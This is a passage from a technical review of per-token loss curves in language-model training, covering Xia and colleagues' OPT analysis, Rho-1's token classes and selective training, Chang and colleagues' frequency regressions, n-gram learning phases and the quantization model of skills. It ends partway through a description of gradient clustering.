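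Testing every model on the same tokens gives a cleaner comparison. Tokens that stagnate in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after 10% of training also stagnate in larger models, but many that stagnate in the largest model are still improving in smaller ones. When Xia and colleagues plotted each group's perplexity against the model's overall validation perplexity instead of training compute, the curves for different model sizes largely overlapped. Models with the same overall perplexity therefore tend to do about equally well on each group of tokens. This could be because they acquire the same mechanisms in the same order, or because they all learn frequent and easy tokens first.

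Xia and colleagues found no sudden phase change like the induction bump, but this is not strong evidence against such changes. Their analysis starts at 10% of training, which excludes the first 30 billion tokens, and induction heads usually form well before then. For the three largest models, even the first checkpoint comes after about 8 billion tokens. The plotted curves are also averages, which can hide sudden drops.

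### Rising loss and double descent

Xia and colleagues took the tokens whose perplexity rose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and followed them in larger models, where their average perplexity rose and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. For tokens whose perplexity rose in the 6.7-billion-parameter model, only the largest model reached the second descent. For tokens whose perplexity rose in the largest model, perplexity mostly fell in the smaller ones, though it began to rise near the end of training in the models with 13 and 30 billion parameters.

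Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may first overfit to these tokens and later generalize better. But they have no concrete explanation and do not know whether the pattern is an artifact of the data, the training objective or the optimization. They found no obvious difference between these tokens and the rest of the validation set in part of speech or position. Only 180 billion of OPT's 300 billion training tokens were unique, so the effect of repeated data is worth checking.

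Selection can create patterns like this. If researchers pick tokens because their loss is high at one checkpoint, the average curve for those tokens is likely to have a bump there. Lin and colleagues saw a double descent in tokens they had selected at particular checkpoints, and suggest that the selection may have caused it. Selection is less likely to explain the OPT results, because the tokens were selected using one model and the double descent appeared in others. Even so, an average that rises and then falls may not match the curve of any single token. It could combine tokens whose loss rises early and stays high with others whose loss falls late.

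A rise in loss can also be a sign of progress, as Chang and colleagues point out. Xia and colleagues generated text by subtracting the next-token probabilities of a 30-billion-parameter model from those of a 125-million-parameter one, which favours continuations that are likely only under the small model. The texts were grammatical but often implausible. The small model's perplexity on them fell during training, while that of a 1.3-billion-parameter model fell at first and then rose, as the larger model began to assign lower probability to this kind of text.

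### The four classes in Rho-1

Lin and colleagues also fit a straight line to each curve, but they use the loss instead of perplexity and assign every token to a class. Their already trained model was TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters. For checkpoints numbered 0 to n, they find the values of a and b that minimize

Σ (lᵢ − (a·i + b))²

where lᵢ is the token's loss at checkpoint i. The fitted change is ΔL = a·n, the height of the line at the last checkpoint minus its height at the first. If ΔL is between −0.2 and 0.2, they compare the token's actual final loss with the average loss of all tokens at the last checkpoint.

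| Class | Rule | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| High to low | ΔL < −0.2 | 26% |
| Low to high | ΔL > 0.2 | 12% |
| Low to low | −0.2 ≤ ΔL ≤ 0.2, final loss at or below average | 51% |
| High to high | −0.2 ≤ ΔL ≤ 0.2, final loss above average | 11% |

The categories are broader than their names suggest. A token counts as "high to low" whether its loss falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.2 or from 9 to 8. A flat token counts as "low" if its loss is below average. If the average is 2 nats, that includes a flat token to which the model gives a probability of only 15%.

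Splitting the flat tokens by loss level is still an improvement. Xia and colleagues' term "stagnated" implied that tokens whose perplexity barely changes have been learned, but Lin and colleagues object that some may not have been. Under Lin and colleagues' rule, 62% of tokens had flat curves, and almost a fifth of those ended with above-average loss.

Many of the tokens classed as flat had losses that fluctuated throughout training. Lin and colleagues looked at the text around some of the most variable ones. Most came from messy passages with custom symbols, gibberish, timetables or bibliographic references. Others were ordinary conjunctions, word endings and punctuation marks in normal text. One passage with all four classes marked is a forum thread about an exam problem, where algebra alternates with usernames, dates and post counts. There are no counts of how common each kind of text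 is in each class.

### What a straight line loses

A token's loss may fall, rise and fall again. The first row of this table shows an invented example, with losses in nats at seven checkpoints. The average loss of all tokens at the last checkpoint is assumed to be 2.

| Token's losses | Fitted change ΔL | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 0 | Low to low |
| 4, 1, 1, 4, 4, 1, 1 | −1.29 | High to low |
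| 4, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 4 | +1.93 | Low to high |
| 4, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | −3.21 | High to low |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 | −3.21 | High to low |

In the first row, the probability of the correct token rises from about 2% to 37%, falls back to 2% and rises to 37% again. The early high value balances the later ones, so the best-fit line is exactly flat. Because the loss ends below average, the rule puts this token in the same class as a comma that the model has predicted well throughout training.

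The second row is the same curve with the last fall one checkpoint earlier, and the third is the same curve with no second fall before the end of training. Each change moves the token into a different class. A study that stopped one checkpoint sooner could therefore classify the token differently, even though the model's learning had not changed.

Xia and colleagues would leave the curve in the first row unclassified. Its slope is zero, so it is neither falling nor rising, but it isn't stagnated either, because its perplexity starts at about 55 and ends at about 3, far from the average of 15. Leaving it unclassified seems better than giving it a misleading label, but it means the most eventful curves go unclassified. Chang and colleagues' measure of forgetting, which adds up the rises, would include the 3-nat increase.

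The last two rows show a different way that information is lost. Each token's loss drops sharply once, at the third checkpoint for one and the sixth for the other. The fitted change is the same for both, so even the exact value of ΔL, which contains more information than the class, doesn't distinguish them.

### What the classes can and can't explain

The classes in both studies mostly leave out the timing of a drop, which is the main clue to a shared mechanism. They are based on whether a token's loss had a net change over a chosen period and, for Lin and colleagues, on how high a flat token's loss was at the end.

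A model may predict one token by copying and another from stored bigram frequencies, and have low loss on both from the first checkpoint onward. The rules then put both tokens in the same class, although removing the induction heads would mainly affect the first. Neither study removes parts of a model to see which predictions get worse, and neither compares the classes with tokens matched for frequency. The stagnated tokens in OPT are mostly very common English types, so frequency is an obvious alternative explanation.

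Both studies used fixed rules for purposes other than finding mechanisms. Xia and colleagues wanted to compare learning in models of different sizes, and fixed rules are well suited to that. If each model had its own clusters, it would be harder to tell whether the same token had behaved differently or the cluster boundaries had moved. Lin and colleagues wanted to know where further training might help, so it was sensible to measure the level of the loss and its net change.

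This is a good defence of the classes, but not of every conclusion drawn from them. Lin and colleagues suggest that loss probably stays high on some tokens because the text is inherently unpredictable. Xia and colleagues conclude that tokens whose loss rises must share some intrinsic property of language. Both ideas are plausible, but similar loss curves aren't enough to establish either.

### Training only on selected tokens

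Lin and colleagues turned their observations into a training method, selective language modeling. They first train a reference model on a small, high-quality dataset. Then they calculate each training token's excess loss:

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

Within each batch, the method keeps the tokens with the highest excess loss, 60% of them for TinyLlama and 70% for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The model still receives the whole text as input, but the other tokens don't count toward the training loss.

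Suppose the model's loss on a term in a proof is 4 nats and the reference model's is 1.5. The excess is 2.5 nats, so the model apparently has something to learn. For a random digit in a username, both losses might be about 2.3 nats, and for an easy comma both might be 0.1. The excess is close to zero for both tokens, so training would probably skip them.

The four classes motivated the method, but the method doesn't use them. It chooses tokens by excess loss, which depends on two models at one moment, not on the shape of a token's loss curve. If the method succeeds, that would show that choosing tokens by excess loss is useful, but not that the four classes are the right way to divide them.

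After training on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, TinyLlama's reported average score on nine benchmarks was 21.6% with ordinary training and 38.1% with selection. Selection raised Mistral's average from 55.8% to 66.2%. In a separate run on 80 billion tokens of mostly general text and code, selection improved TinyLlama's average on 15 benchmarks by 6.8%.

But much of the gain in mathematics may come from the reference data. The reference model learned from half a billion tokens of curated and synthetic mathematics, which are probably closer to the benchmark problems than ordinary web pages are. The model with ordinary training had no access to this information, even indirectly. Lin and colleagues also tested selection with a reference model trained only on the web pages themselves. Six benchmarks appear in both experiments:

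| TinyLlama's training | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 21.5% |
| 60% of tokens, reference model trained on the same web pages | 24.8% |
| 60% of tokens, reference model trained on curated mathematics | 44.1% |

Selection without the curated data adds about 3 points, compared with almost 23 with it. The comparison isn't exact, because the runs without curated data select tokens by the reference model's own loss and uncertainty instead of by excess loss. It still suggests that skipping noisy tokens is only a small part of the benefit. A run that left out 40% of tokens at random, like the control in Şahin and colleagues' study of copying, would have helped separate these effects further.

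The loss on the unselected tokens rose considerably during selective training, so a token's loss curve can rise simply because the training objective leaves that token out.

Later results are mixed. *ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) used Rho-1 as a baseline when training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch on general text. Rho-1 averaged 38.53% accuracy on nine benchmarks, compared with 38.52% for ordinary training. The paper's own method reached 39.0% to 39.4% by keeping the tokens with the highest loss or uncertainty, which should include many of the noisy tokens that Rho-1 is designed to exclude. These differences are small, and the comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing method, but Rho-1's gain clearly failed to reproduce in this setting. This doesn't contradict the original result, which was for larger, already trained models learning mathematics.

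Chai, Li and colleagues (2025) are more positive in *Unlocking Full Efficiency of Token Filtering in Large Language Model Training*. They used their own system to apply the same selection rule to models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, and report performance up to 26.6% better than with ordinary training. *ssToken* (2025), a study of token selection in fine-tuning, also describes the gains from reference models as substantial, but looks for a more practical method.

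Selecting tokens saves little time by itself. Chai and colleagues estimate that dropping 40% of the tokens speeds up TinyLlama's training by at most 1.2%, because the dropped tokens still serve as context for the others and so are still involved in most of the calculations that update the weights. Their system also removes the dropped tokens from parts of these calculations, which cuts training time by up to 34.7% when it drops half of the tokens. In Bal and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, their own method took 9.9 to 11.7 hours to reach a target loss, compared with 5.3 hours for ordinary training. Rho-1 took nearly twice as long as their method.

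Choosing tokens can have much larger effects when the aim is to prevent learning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filtered tokens from the training data to keep models from becoming good at an unwanted subject. For the largest models, this slowed learning of the subject as much as cutting computing power more than 7,000-fold would have, compared with about 30-fold for removing whole documents.

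## A million curves from five training runs: how much frequency explains

Most of the tokens that Xia and colleagues classed as stagnated were common words and punctuation marks, so frequency might explain much of how a token's loss changes during training. Chang and colleagues tested this on a million tokens. In their models, frequency accounts for about three quarters of the variation in when a token's loss first falls substantially, but less than a tenth of the variation in how much it rises again.

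Frequency's strong effect on timing supports the view that tokens with similar loss curves are merely about equally common and equally hard to predict. Its weak effect on rises in loss leaves room for other explanations, which may not involve shared mechanisms.

### Five runs and five measures

Chang and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter language model five times, using the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). Each run started from different random weights and used the same 5.1 billion tokens of English web text in a different random order. A run lasted a million steps of 32,768 tokens each, or about 6.4 passes through the text.

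For the test set, they took ten tokens from each of 100,000 sequences that the models had not trained on. They recorded the surprisal of all million tokens at 222 checkpoints per run, smoothed the curves, and summarized them with five measures:

- **Final surprisal** is the average surprisal over the last quarter of training.
- **Variability across steps** is the standard deviation of surprisal over the same period. It measures how much the loss still fluctuates late in training.
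- **Age of acquisition** is the logarithm of the step at which the smoothed curve first gets halfway from random guessing to its lowest value.
- **Forgettability** is the sum of all the rises along the smoothed curve.
- **Variability across runs** is the average squared distance between the token's smoothed curves in different runs.

Suppose a smoothed curve starts at 15.6 bits, falls to 4, rises to 7, falls to 3 and ends at 5. Its forgettability is 3 + 2 = 5 bits. The second fall could come 100,000 steps later without changing this score or the age of acquisition, so two tokens can have the same scores even if their losses drop at different times.

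The term "age of acquisition" comes from research on children, where it means the age at which half of all children say a given word. Chang and Bergen adapted it to models in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) and chose the halfway rule. They also considered using the midpoint of a fitted S-curve, but that midpoint can be far off when the data cover only part of the S. For the word "for" in one model, the fitted upper plateau was above 156,000 bits, although random guessing gives a loss of only 14.9 bits. Judged by the midpoint, the model would have learned "for" a tiny fraction of a step into training.

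### The same token in another run

A token's loss curve is very similar from run to run. Chang and colleagues measured the distance from each token's curve in one run to the curves in another. The median token's curve was closer to its own curve in the other run than to those of 99.93% of other tokens. In a set of a million, about 700 other tokens would still have a closer curve. Even the peaks and dips often match. Wang and colleagues also saw similar curves for the same token in three independent runs.

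A shared order of training data can't explain this, because each run trained on the passages in a different order. One pass through the text took about 156,000 steps, and a given passage could first appear anywhere in that span. If the loss on a token dropped because the model had just trained on a similar passage, the drop would come at very different times in different runs.

However, all five runs used the same text, architecture, tokenizer and learning-rate schedule. Every word and phrase was equally common in each run, so we would expect stable curves if frequency determined everything, but also if the models acquired the same mechanisms in the same order.

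The 99.93% figure is also weaker evidence about timing than it seems. The distance between two curves depends on their levels as well as their shapes, and levels are very stable, with final surprisal correlating at 0.98 between runs. A token that ends near 11 bits in every run will be far from most other tokens even if its drops come at different times. The correlations of 0.84 for age of acquisition and 0.79 for forgettability are more direct evidence that the rises and falls recur across runs. Late fluctuations are less consistent, at 0.65.

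### Why some learning may have to wait

Chang and colleagues also infer from the stable curves that models can learn some things only after they have learned others. Each training batch is a random sample of the same text, so the distribution of the data stays the same throughout training, and the runs trained on different batches at any given step. If the loss on a token still falls sharply at about the same step in every run, the models must have reached some state by then that they weren't in at the start.

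This inference is reasonable, but the sudden drop may depend only on what the model has already learned about the same prediction, not on a different skill. The parts of a single prediction may improve slowly until each is good enough to help the other, like the two numbers whose product had to be 1. A rare phrase may also need a certain number of examples before the model's partial knowledge of it affects the prediction much.

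The learning rate is another possible cause. In all five runs it rose for the first 10,000 steps and then declined, so the size of the updates changed on the same schedule. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) provides some evidence against this explanation. Belrose, Pope and colleagues trained variants of two small Pythia models in which the learning rate rose for longer, and found no consistent effect on the overall shape of the loss curves. However, their curves are averages over artificial text, and the drops in a curve can shift to different steps without changing its overall shape.

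A stable order of learning doesn't show that one skill depends on another either. Chang and colleagues cite Evanson, Lakretz and King, who found that models learn grammatical abilities in similar orders but largely in parallel, with most abilities improving from the start of training. To show dependence, researchers would have to change the availability of one skill and see whether the other changes. Olsson and colleagues did something like this for induction heads when they removed the need for a previous-token head. The five GPT-2 runs include no such intervention.

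### How much frequency and phrases explain

Chang and colleagues fitted a linear regression for each of the five measures, averaged over the runs, to find out which properties of the text predict a token's curve. They started with the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training text, then added its 5-gram probability, which is how often the token follows the four tokens before it. If the full sequence never occurs in the training text, this estimate falls back on shorter ones.

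The remaining predictors were the length of the context, the average frequency of the words in it, the variety of contexts in which the token appears, and its part of speech, including its position within a word. The table gives the share of variance that each step explains:

| Measure | Frequency alone | Added by 5-gram probability | Added by the other four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final surprisal | 26.8% | 32.5% | 2.0% | 61.2% |
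| Variability across steps | 24.8% | 5.0% | 1.7% | 31.5% |
| Age of acquisition | 76.3% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 78.1% |
| Forgettability | 8.3% | 14.9% | 4.1% | 27.2% |
| Variability across runs | 19.5% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 28.1% |

(Because of rounding, the parts don't always add up exactly.) Frequent tokens reach lower surprisal, get there earlier, fluctuate less and have smaller rises. The other four predictors add little to any measure, and letting the continuous predictors interact would add less than 3 percentage points.

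The split between the first two columns depends partly on which predictor gets credit for what the two have in common. Frequency and 5-gram probability are correlated at 0.63, since common tokens tend to be likely in most contexts. Chang and colleagues credited the overlap to frequency and used only the remaining part of 5-gram probability as the second predictor. The opposite choice would have made frequency appear less important, but the two together would have explained the same amount.

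Some of the 76.3% for age of acquisition probably comes from the halfway rule. Suppose the model's best surprisal for a token is 4 bits. The halfway point between random guessing and that best is then 9.8 bits, or a probability of about 1 in 900. If the token makes up more than 1/900 of all text, the model reaches that point as soon as it has learned how common the token is, before it uses the context at all. For the most common tokens, the age of acquisition therefore mainly reflects when the model learns their frequency. A copying mechanism that later lowered the loss from 8 bits to 4 would not change it.

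Averaging over contexts makes frequency look even more important. Chang and Bergen averaged the surprisal of each of 611 words over up to 512 occurrences. Frequency alone then explained 91% to 94% of the variance in age of acquisition across four types of model, compared with only 1% for children. The first words that all the models learned included "a", "and" and "for", and the last included "bib", "popsicle" and "zebra".

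We can't attribute the whole gap between 76% and over 90% to averaging, because the models and training data differ from those of the million-token study. But it makes sense that curves for single tokens would be less predictable, since each token has its own context. Wang and colleagues find that average learning time also rises with the length of context a prediction needs.

Forgettability is the only measure other than final surprisal for which 5-gram probability adds more explanatory power than frequency has alone. Losses rise more on tokens that are unlikely to follow the preceding words, whether or not the tokens themselves are rare. With the other predictors held constant, losses also rise more on pieces of words than on whole words, although pieces after the first end up with relatively low surprisal.

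These percentages measure association, so they don't separate the effect of frequency from the effect of mechanisms. For example, names are often rare, and models can often predict them by copying from earlier in the passage. If copying develops later than the prediction of common words, frequency will predict learning time partly because it predicts which mechanism a token needs. Mechanisms could then account for some of the 76.3%, and untested properties of the text could account for some of the rest.

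### What the regressions leave unexplained

The regressions leave between 22% and 73% of the variance unexplained, depending on the measure. Some of this must be noise from each run's random weights and data order. The correlations between runs give a rough idea of how much.

Suppose that a token's score in each run is a stable part plus independent noise. If the correlation between single runs is r, the stable part accounts for this share of the variance in an average over five runs:

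5r / (1 + 4r)

For forgettability, r is 0.79, which gives about 95%. The text properties explain only 27%, so about 68% of the variance is stable from run to run but unexplained. The same calculation for the other measures within a run gives:

| Measure | Stable across runs | Explained by the six predictors | Stable but unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final surprisal | Over 99% | 61% | 38% |
| Variability across steps | 90% | 32% | 59% |
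| Age of acquisition | 96% | 78% | 18% |
| Forgettability | 95% | 27% | 68% |

These estimates come from summary figures and assume independent noise, but they make it very unlikely that most of the unexplained variation is random.

Some of it could well come from mechanisms. Chang and colleagues' examples of highly forgettable tokens include "lane" in a passage about an app-building tool called fastlane. The name appears earlier in the passage, so an induction head could help predict "lane" when "fast" comes up again. All five runs show similar rises and falls on this token. Removing induction heads at several checkpoints to see when the prediction gets worse could test whether they are responsible, but the study includes no such tests.

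Simple patterns in the text could also account for a lot of the remainder. A 5-gram model misses longer stock phrases and patterns with gaps, where one word predicts another a few tokens later regardless of what comes between them. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) includes such patterns among those a small model learns in the second of Hoogland and colleagues' five stages, before previous-token heads form. The topic of a passage makes some words more likely too. All of these would be the same in every run because the runs used the same training text. Training each run on a different sample of web pages would measure how much of the stability depends on the exact text.

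Even stable curves may not form meaningful clusters. The remainder describes how each token compares with itself in another run, while clustering compares different tokens, and two tokens could each have a highly reproducible curve for unrelated reasons. To show that a cluster reflects a shared mechanism, researchers need to compare it with tokens of similar frequency and difficulty from outside the cluster, which the regressions don't do.

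### From word frequencies to longer phrases

Frequency matters so much early on because it is nearly all that models learn at first. At step 100, Chang and colleagues had the models complete short pieces of text, and 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a period. At step 1,000, 86.5% of the completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000 most completions were coherent sentences, though still repetitive.

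The surprisals follow a similar progression. Around step 1,000 they are most similar to those of a unigram model, which predicts every token from its overall frequency alone. Their similarity to a bigram model peaks next, then to 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models. The five runs agree with each other most at almost exactly the point where they most resemble the unigram model. They then diverge slightly until around the 5-gram peak and become more similar again for the rest of training.

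Chang and Bergen had already found the unigram and bigram phases in several architectures. They measured the distance between a model's full set of next-token probabilities and those of the n-gram models. The distance to the unigram probabilities first shrank and then grew as the model improved, so the early resemblance can't just be a by-product of getting closer to real text.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) extended this to 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Many of the checkpoints came from *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 training runs to the Pythia family so that five model sizes have ten random seeds each. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen also trained their own transformer, Mamba and RWKV models. Of these three architectures, only the transformer uses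 attention.

The main test set was 77,999 words, each in a different sentence that did not appear in the models' training data. The peaks came in the same order in every kind of model, but their timing varied more. Larger Pythia models usually reached each phase earlier than smaller ones, while the larger of two GPT-2 models reached the phases later than the smaller one.

Michaelov and colleagues then used three properties to predict the log-probabilities that a model assigned to the words at each checkpoint: frequency, 5-gram probability, and how similar in meaning the word was to its context. They measured similarity with word vectors, lists of numbers that are close together for words used in similar ways. The regressions reveal three phases:

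1. The weight on frequency rises sharply, while the weight on 5-gram probability stays near zero or dips slightly below it.
2. The weight on frequency falls as that on 5-gram probability rises.
3. The weights change more slowly and begin to level off.

At the peak of the frequency effect, the three properties explain 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. This share then falls, most in the largest models, but stays at 50% or more. It is below 50% only in the first steps, up to step 128 at most. Using n-gram counts from a different corpus made little difference.

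Michaelov and colleagues' results are impressive for such simple predictors, but they compare words at a single checkpoint, whereas the regressions on the million curves compare the shapes of curves over time. If surprisals at some checkpoint had a standard deviation of 4 bits and the predictors explained 75% of the variance, the errors would still have a standard deviation of 2 bits. Errors that large could easily hide a 2-bit drop on a group of tokens that share a mechanism. The fit is also best, unsurprisingly, when the models predict mainly from frequency.

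We can't infer how a network produces its predictions from their resemblance to a bigram model's. Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence that transformers contain circuits for bigrams, and that attention heads which copy n-grams from the context form only after the model has learned n-grams from its training data. The n-gram phases and the development of mechanisms may be two descriptions of the same process.

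This complicates the deflationary view. If the losses on many tokens fall together during the bigram phase, the tokens may all depend on a circuit that uses the previous token, and so share a mechanism as well as a statistical property. But the network may still store each bigram separately within that circuit, so whether the tokens share a mechanism depends on how finely one divides the network into mechanisms.

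### Early ages of acquisition for tokens the model never learns

Among tokens of equal frequency, those with higher 5-gram probability have slightly later ages of acquisition. This looks backwards, because a token that usually follows the preceding words should be easier to learn. The result exposes a flaw in the measure.

The halfway rule depends on each token's own lowest surprisal, which for some tokens is barely below random guessing. For example, a very unlikely token's surprisal might start at 15.6 bits, dip to 15.0 at step 800, then climb to 18 and stay there. Its curve would cross the halfway point of 15.3 bits within the first 800 steps, so the token would get one of the earliest ages of acquisition in the dataset, even though the model never predicts it much better than random guessing.

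Chang and colleagues looked at the 122 tokens in both the lowest 1% for 5-gram probability and the earliest 1% for age of acquisition. For 89% of them, surprisal reached its minimum in the first 1,000 steps and then rose and fluctuated by more than 2.5 bits. For 96%, surprisal never fell more than 5% below the level of random guessing. The model seems never to have really learned these tokens, which would explain their early ages of acquisition.

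Low forgettability can also be misleading, because a token can score low when the model has learned almost nothing about it. Only 32 tokens had both very low forgettability and very high final surprisal, and for 78% of these, surprisal always stayed within 20% of its starting value.

### When a better model has a higher loss

Forgettability counts every rise in surprisal, including rises that come from better predictions. For example, in the unusual sentence "She poured a cup of sand", a model in the unigram phase might give "sand" a probability of 1 in 30,000, roughly its share of all text. Once the model has learned that "coffee" and "tea" are much more likely here, that probability might drop to 1 in a million. The surprisal rises by about 5 bits, even though the model has become better at completing the phrase.

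This probably explains part of the link between forgettability and 5-gram probability. Words that rarely follow the preceding phrase, like "sand" here, lose probability as the model learns which words usually follow it.

A token's loss can even rise before the model has learned anything about it to forget. Chang and Bergen show this for "lollipop". Random guessing gives every token the same probability, which is far too high for a rare word, so the model's surprisal on "lollipop" rises above the level of random guessing when it learns the overall token frequencies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, surprisal on a word that makes up one in a million tokens would rise from 15.6 bits to 19.9. Forgettability includes this 4.3-bit rise, even though surprisal had not fallen first.

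Belrose and colleagues demonstrate this more cleanly with artificial text. They generated long sequences by drawing each token at random according to its frequency in Pythia's training data, so context is useless and the best possible strategy is to predict from frequency alone. They also generated text in which each token depends only on the one before it.

On both kinds of text, the average loss of the Pythia models fell until between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The initial fall fits the n-gram phases, since the models were learning the statistics used to generate the text. The loss then rose because the models had begun to rely on longer patterns, which help with real text but not with random sequences. The random seed made very little difference.

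The later fall probably has another cause. Early in training, the 12-billion-parameter model's loss was about the same throughout a sequence, but at later checkpoints it decreased from beginning to end. The model had apparently started to infer the kind of text from the preceding tokens. Belrose and colleagues base this explanation on the timing of the two changes and did not test it by removing parts of the model. If they are right, the curve first fell because the model had learned frequencies from its training data, then fell again because it could also infer them from the context.

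## Do similar curves mean similar gradients? Tokens that need one skill and tokens that need many

Frequency and common phrases explain only part of how tokens' loss curves differ. Gradients are more direct evidence of shared mechanisms than loss curves are, because they show which weights a prediction is sensitive to. Michaud and colleagues used gradients to sort tokens by skill. Two tokens can have identical loss curves while depending on completely separate weights. *SmallToLarge (S2L)* (Yang, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) offers a proof that examples with similar loss curves also have similar gradients, but the proof has a gap. If the proof were right, clustering loss curves would be a low-compute way to find tokens that use the same weights.

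### What a loss curve leaves out

The gradient of a token's loss is a list with one number for each weight in the network. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases, so a weight that plays no part in the prediction gets a zero. If two predictions depend on the same weights in the same way, their gradients point in the same direction. Researchers usually compare gradient directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 for opposite directions.

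In plain gradient descent, one training step changes the loss on token i by approximately

−η × (gᵢ · g)

where η is the learning rate, gᵢ is the token's gradient and g is the average gradient over the training data. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, base a theory of learning on this approximation. Kangaslahti and colleagues use a more general version, which multiplies gᵢ by the actual change in the weights.

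A loss curve gains one number per step, while a gradient has tens of millions of numbers even in a small language model. If two tokens have the same gradient at every step, their losses change by the same amounts, but tokens whose losses change by the same amounts can have different gradients.

Suppose a model has two weights, u and v. The loss on "time" in "Once upon a time" is 2 − u, and the loss on "gentlemen" in "Ladies and gentlemen" is 2 − v. Both weights start at 0, and the phrases are equally common. The two gradients are (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so the average gradient is (−½, −½). With a learning rate of 0.2, each step raises both weights by 0.1 and lowers both losses by 0.1. After ten steps, both losses have fallen from 2 to 1 along identical curves. But the cosine similarity of the gradients was 0 throughout, and resetting u to 0 would undo the learning of "time" without affecting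 "gentlemen".

The curves could have any shape, including a sudden drop, and still match, as long as u affects the first loss in the same way that v affects the second. They would no longer match if "Once upon a time" were twice as common, because its loss would fall twice as fast.

### Skills in order of use

Michaud and colleagues call the basic units of what a model learns "quanta". These are indivisible skills or pieces of knowledge, such as a fact or an algorithm. Their quantization model makes three assumptions:

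- At any point, a model either has or hasn't learned a given skill, and its loss depends on which skills it has.
- Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
- The k-th most common skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

If each token needs at most one skill, and every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it, then the excess loss of a model with n skills (its average loss minus the eventual minimum) is proportional to n^−α. For α = 0.4, the tenth skill is about 25 times rarer than the first, and learning ten times as many skills cuts the excess loss by a factor of about 2.5.

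Their synthetic problem with 500 subtasks satisfies these assumptions by design. Each input has 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 is a 1, which marks the subtask. The answer is the parity of three particular bits among the last 100, meaning whether those three contain an odd or even number of 1s. Knowing only one or two of the three bits doesn't help, so a network can make progress for a while without lowering its loss.

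In *Physics of Skill Learning*, a subtask's learning time was expected to be inversely proportional to its frequency, but in the experiment it was roughly proportional to frequency^−0.81, so a subtask ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long. The paper also finds that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps.

The 300th and 301st most common subtasks differ in frequency by less than 0.5%, so their losses should drop at almost the same time, apart from chance differences. However, the network has to find a different set of bits for each subtask.

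Differences in difficulty can also offset differences in frequency. In the theory of Minniti and colleagues, the time to learn a skill is proportional to κ/p, where p is the share of examples that need it and κ is how hard it is to learn, given what the network already knows. A skill that 1% of examples need can take as long to learn as one that 0.1% need, if it is ten times harder.

### One drop or several

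Most real predictions probably need more than one skill. Borrowing terms from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if predicting it depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on several. They measured the loss on about 10 million test tokens in seven Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply between one model size and the next. More typically, it fell over several increases in size, which suggests that most tokens are polygenic.

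These curves plot loss against model size, not training time. Each point comes from a separately trained network, so the curves can't show when a network learned a skill or whether it later forgot it. A skill that even the smallest model learns produces no drop in these curves, though it would in a training curve.

The distinction still makes sense for training time, where only a monogenic token's loss should have a single main drop. In the synthetic problem, the loss on each subtask drops sharply as networks get larger, just as it does during training. In Pythia, the share of tokens with almost no loss grows both with model size and during training. Xia and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same overall perplexity do about equally well on each group of tokens. All this evidence is indirect. Michaud and colleagues also evaluated four Pythia models at 143 checkpoints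 each, but they report the distribution of losses over all tokens, not the curves of individual tokens.

They warn that a sharp drop in loss as model size increases could be noise, since each size had only one training run. Noise is less of a worry for training curves, because Chang and colleagues found that even the peaks and dips in a token's curve often recur from run to run.

It is harder to infer the number of skills from the shape of a curve. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually learn internal features before suddenly mastering a task, so one sharp drop may come after a model has learned several things separately. A gradual decline may also come from a single skill learned gradually. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes a theory in which networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. Michaud and colleagues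 say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also note that, unlike in the synthetic problem, the losses of real tokens don't fall into a high group and a low group.

Minniti and colleagues produced a clear two-stage curve in a setting where they knew which skills each task combined. They trained a network on 32 tasks, each of which combined its own parity with a parity that all the tasks shared. The answer was 0 if both parities were 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that knows only a task's own parity can be certain of the answer when that parity is 0, which is half the time. When it is 1, the network has to guess and its loss is 1 bit, so its average loss is ½ bit. The loss on one task did level off near ½ bit, then dropped again when the network learned the shared parity.

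Two such tasks may share their second drop but not their first, so clustering whole curves could separate them. Kangaslahti and colleagues try to avoid this by splitting each token's loss along different directions in weight space.

Whether the parts are shared at all can depend on the training data. Minniti and colleagues also varied how often the network saw combined tasks compared with the simpler tasks they build on. When the combined tasks were only slightly more common, the network learned the simpler ones first. When they were five times as common, it learned most of them before the simpler ones, apparently by learning them more directly. None of this work used natural language.

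### Clustering tokens by gradient

To look for quanta in a real language model, Michaud and colleagues clustered tokens by gradient:

1. They chose 10,000 tokens of test text on which the smallest Pythia model had a loss below 0.1 nats, which means that it gave the right token a probability above 90%. If a model can't predict a token, it may have no mechanism for it to find.
2. For each token, they calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights in the attention and MLP layers. They left out the weights that convert tokens into vectors and back, which may reflect the input and output more than the computation in between.
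3. They scaled each gradient to length 1, so that only its direction mattered.
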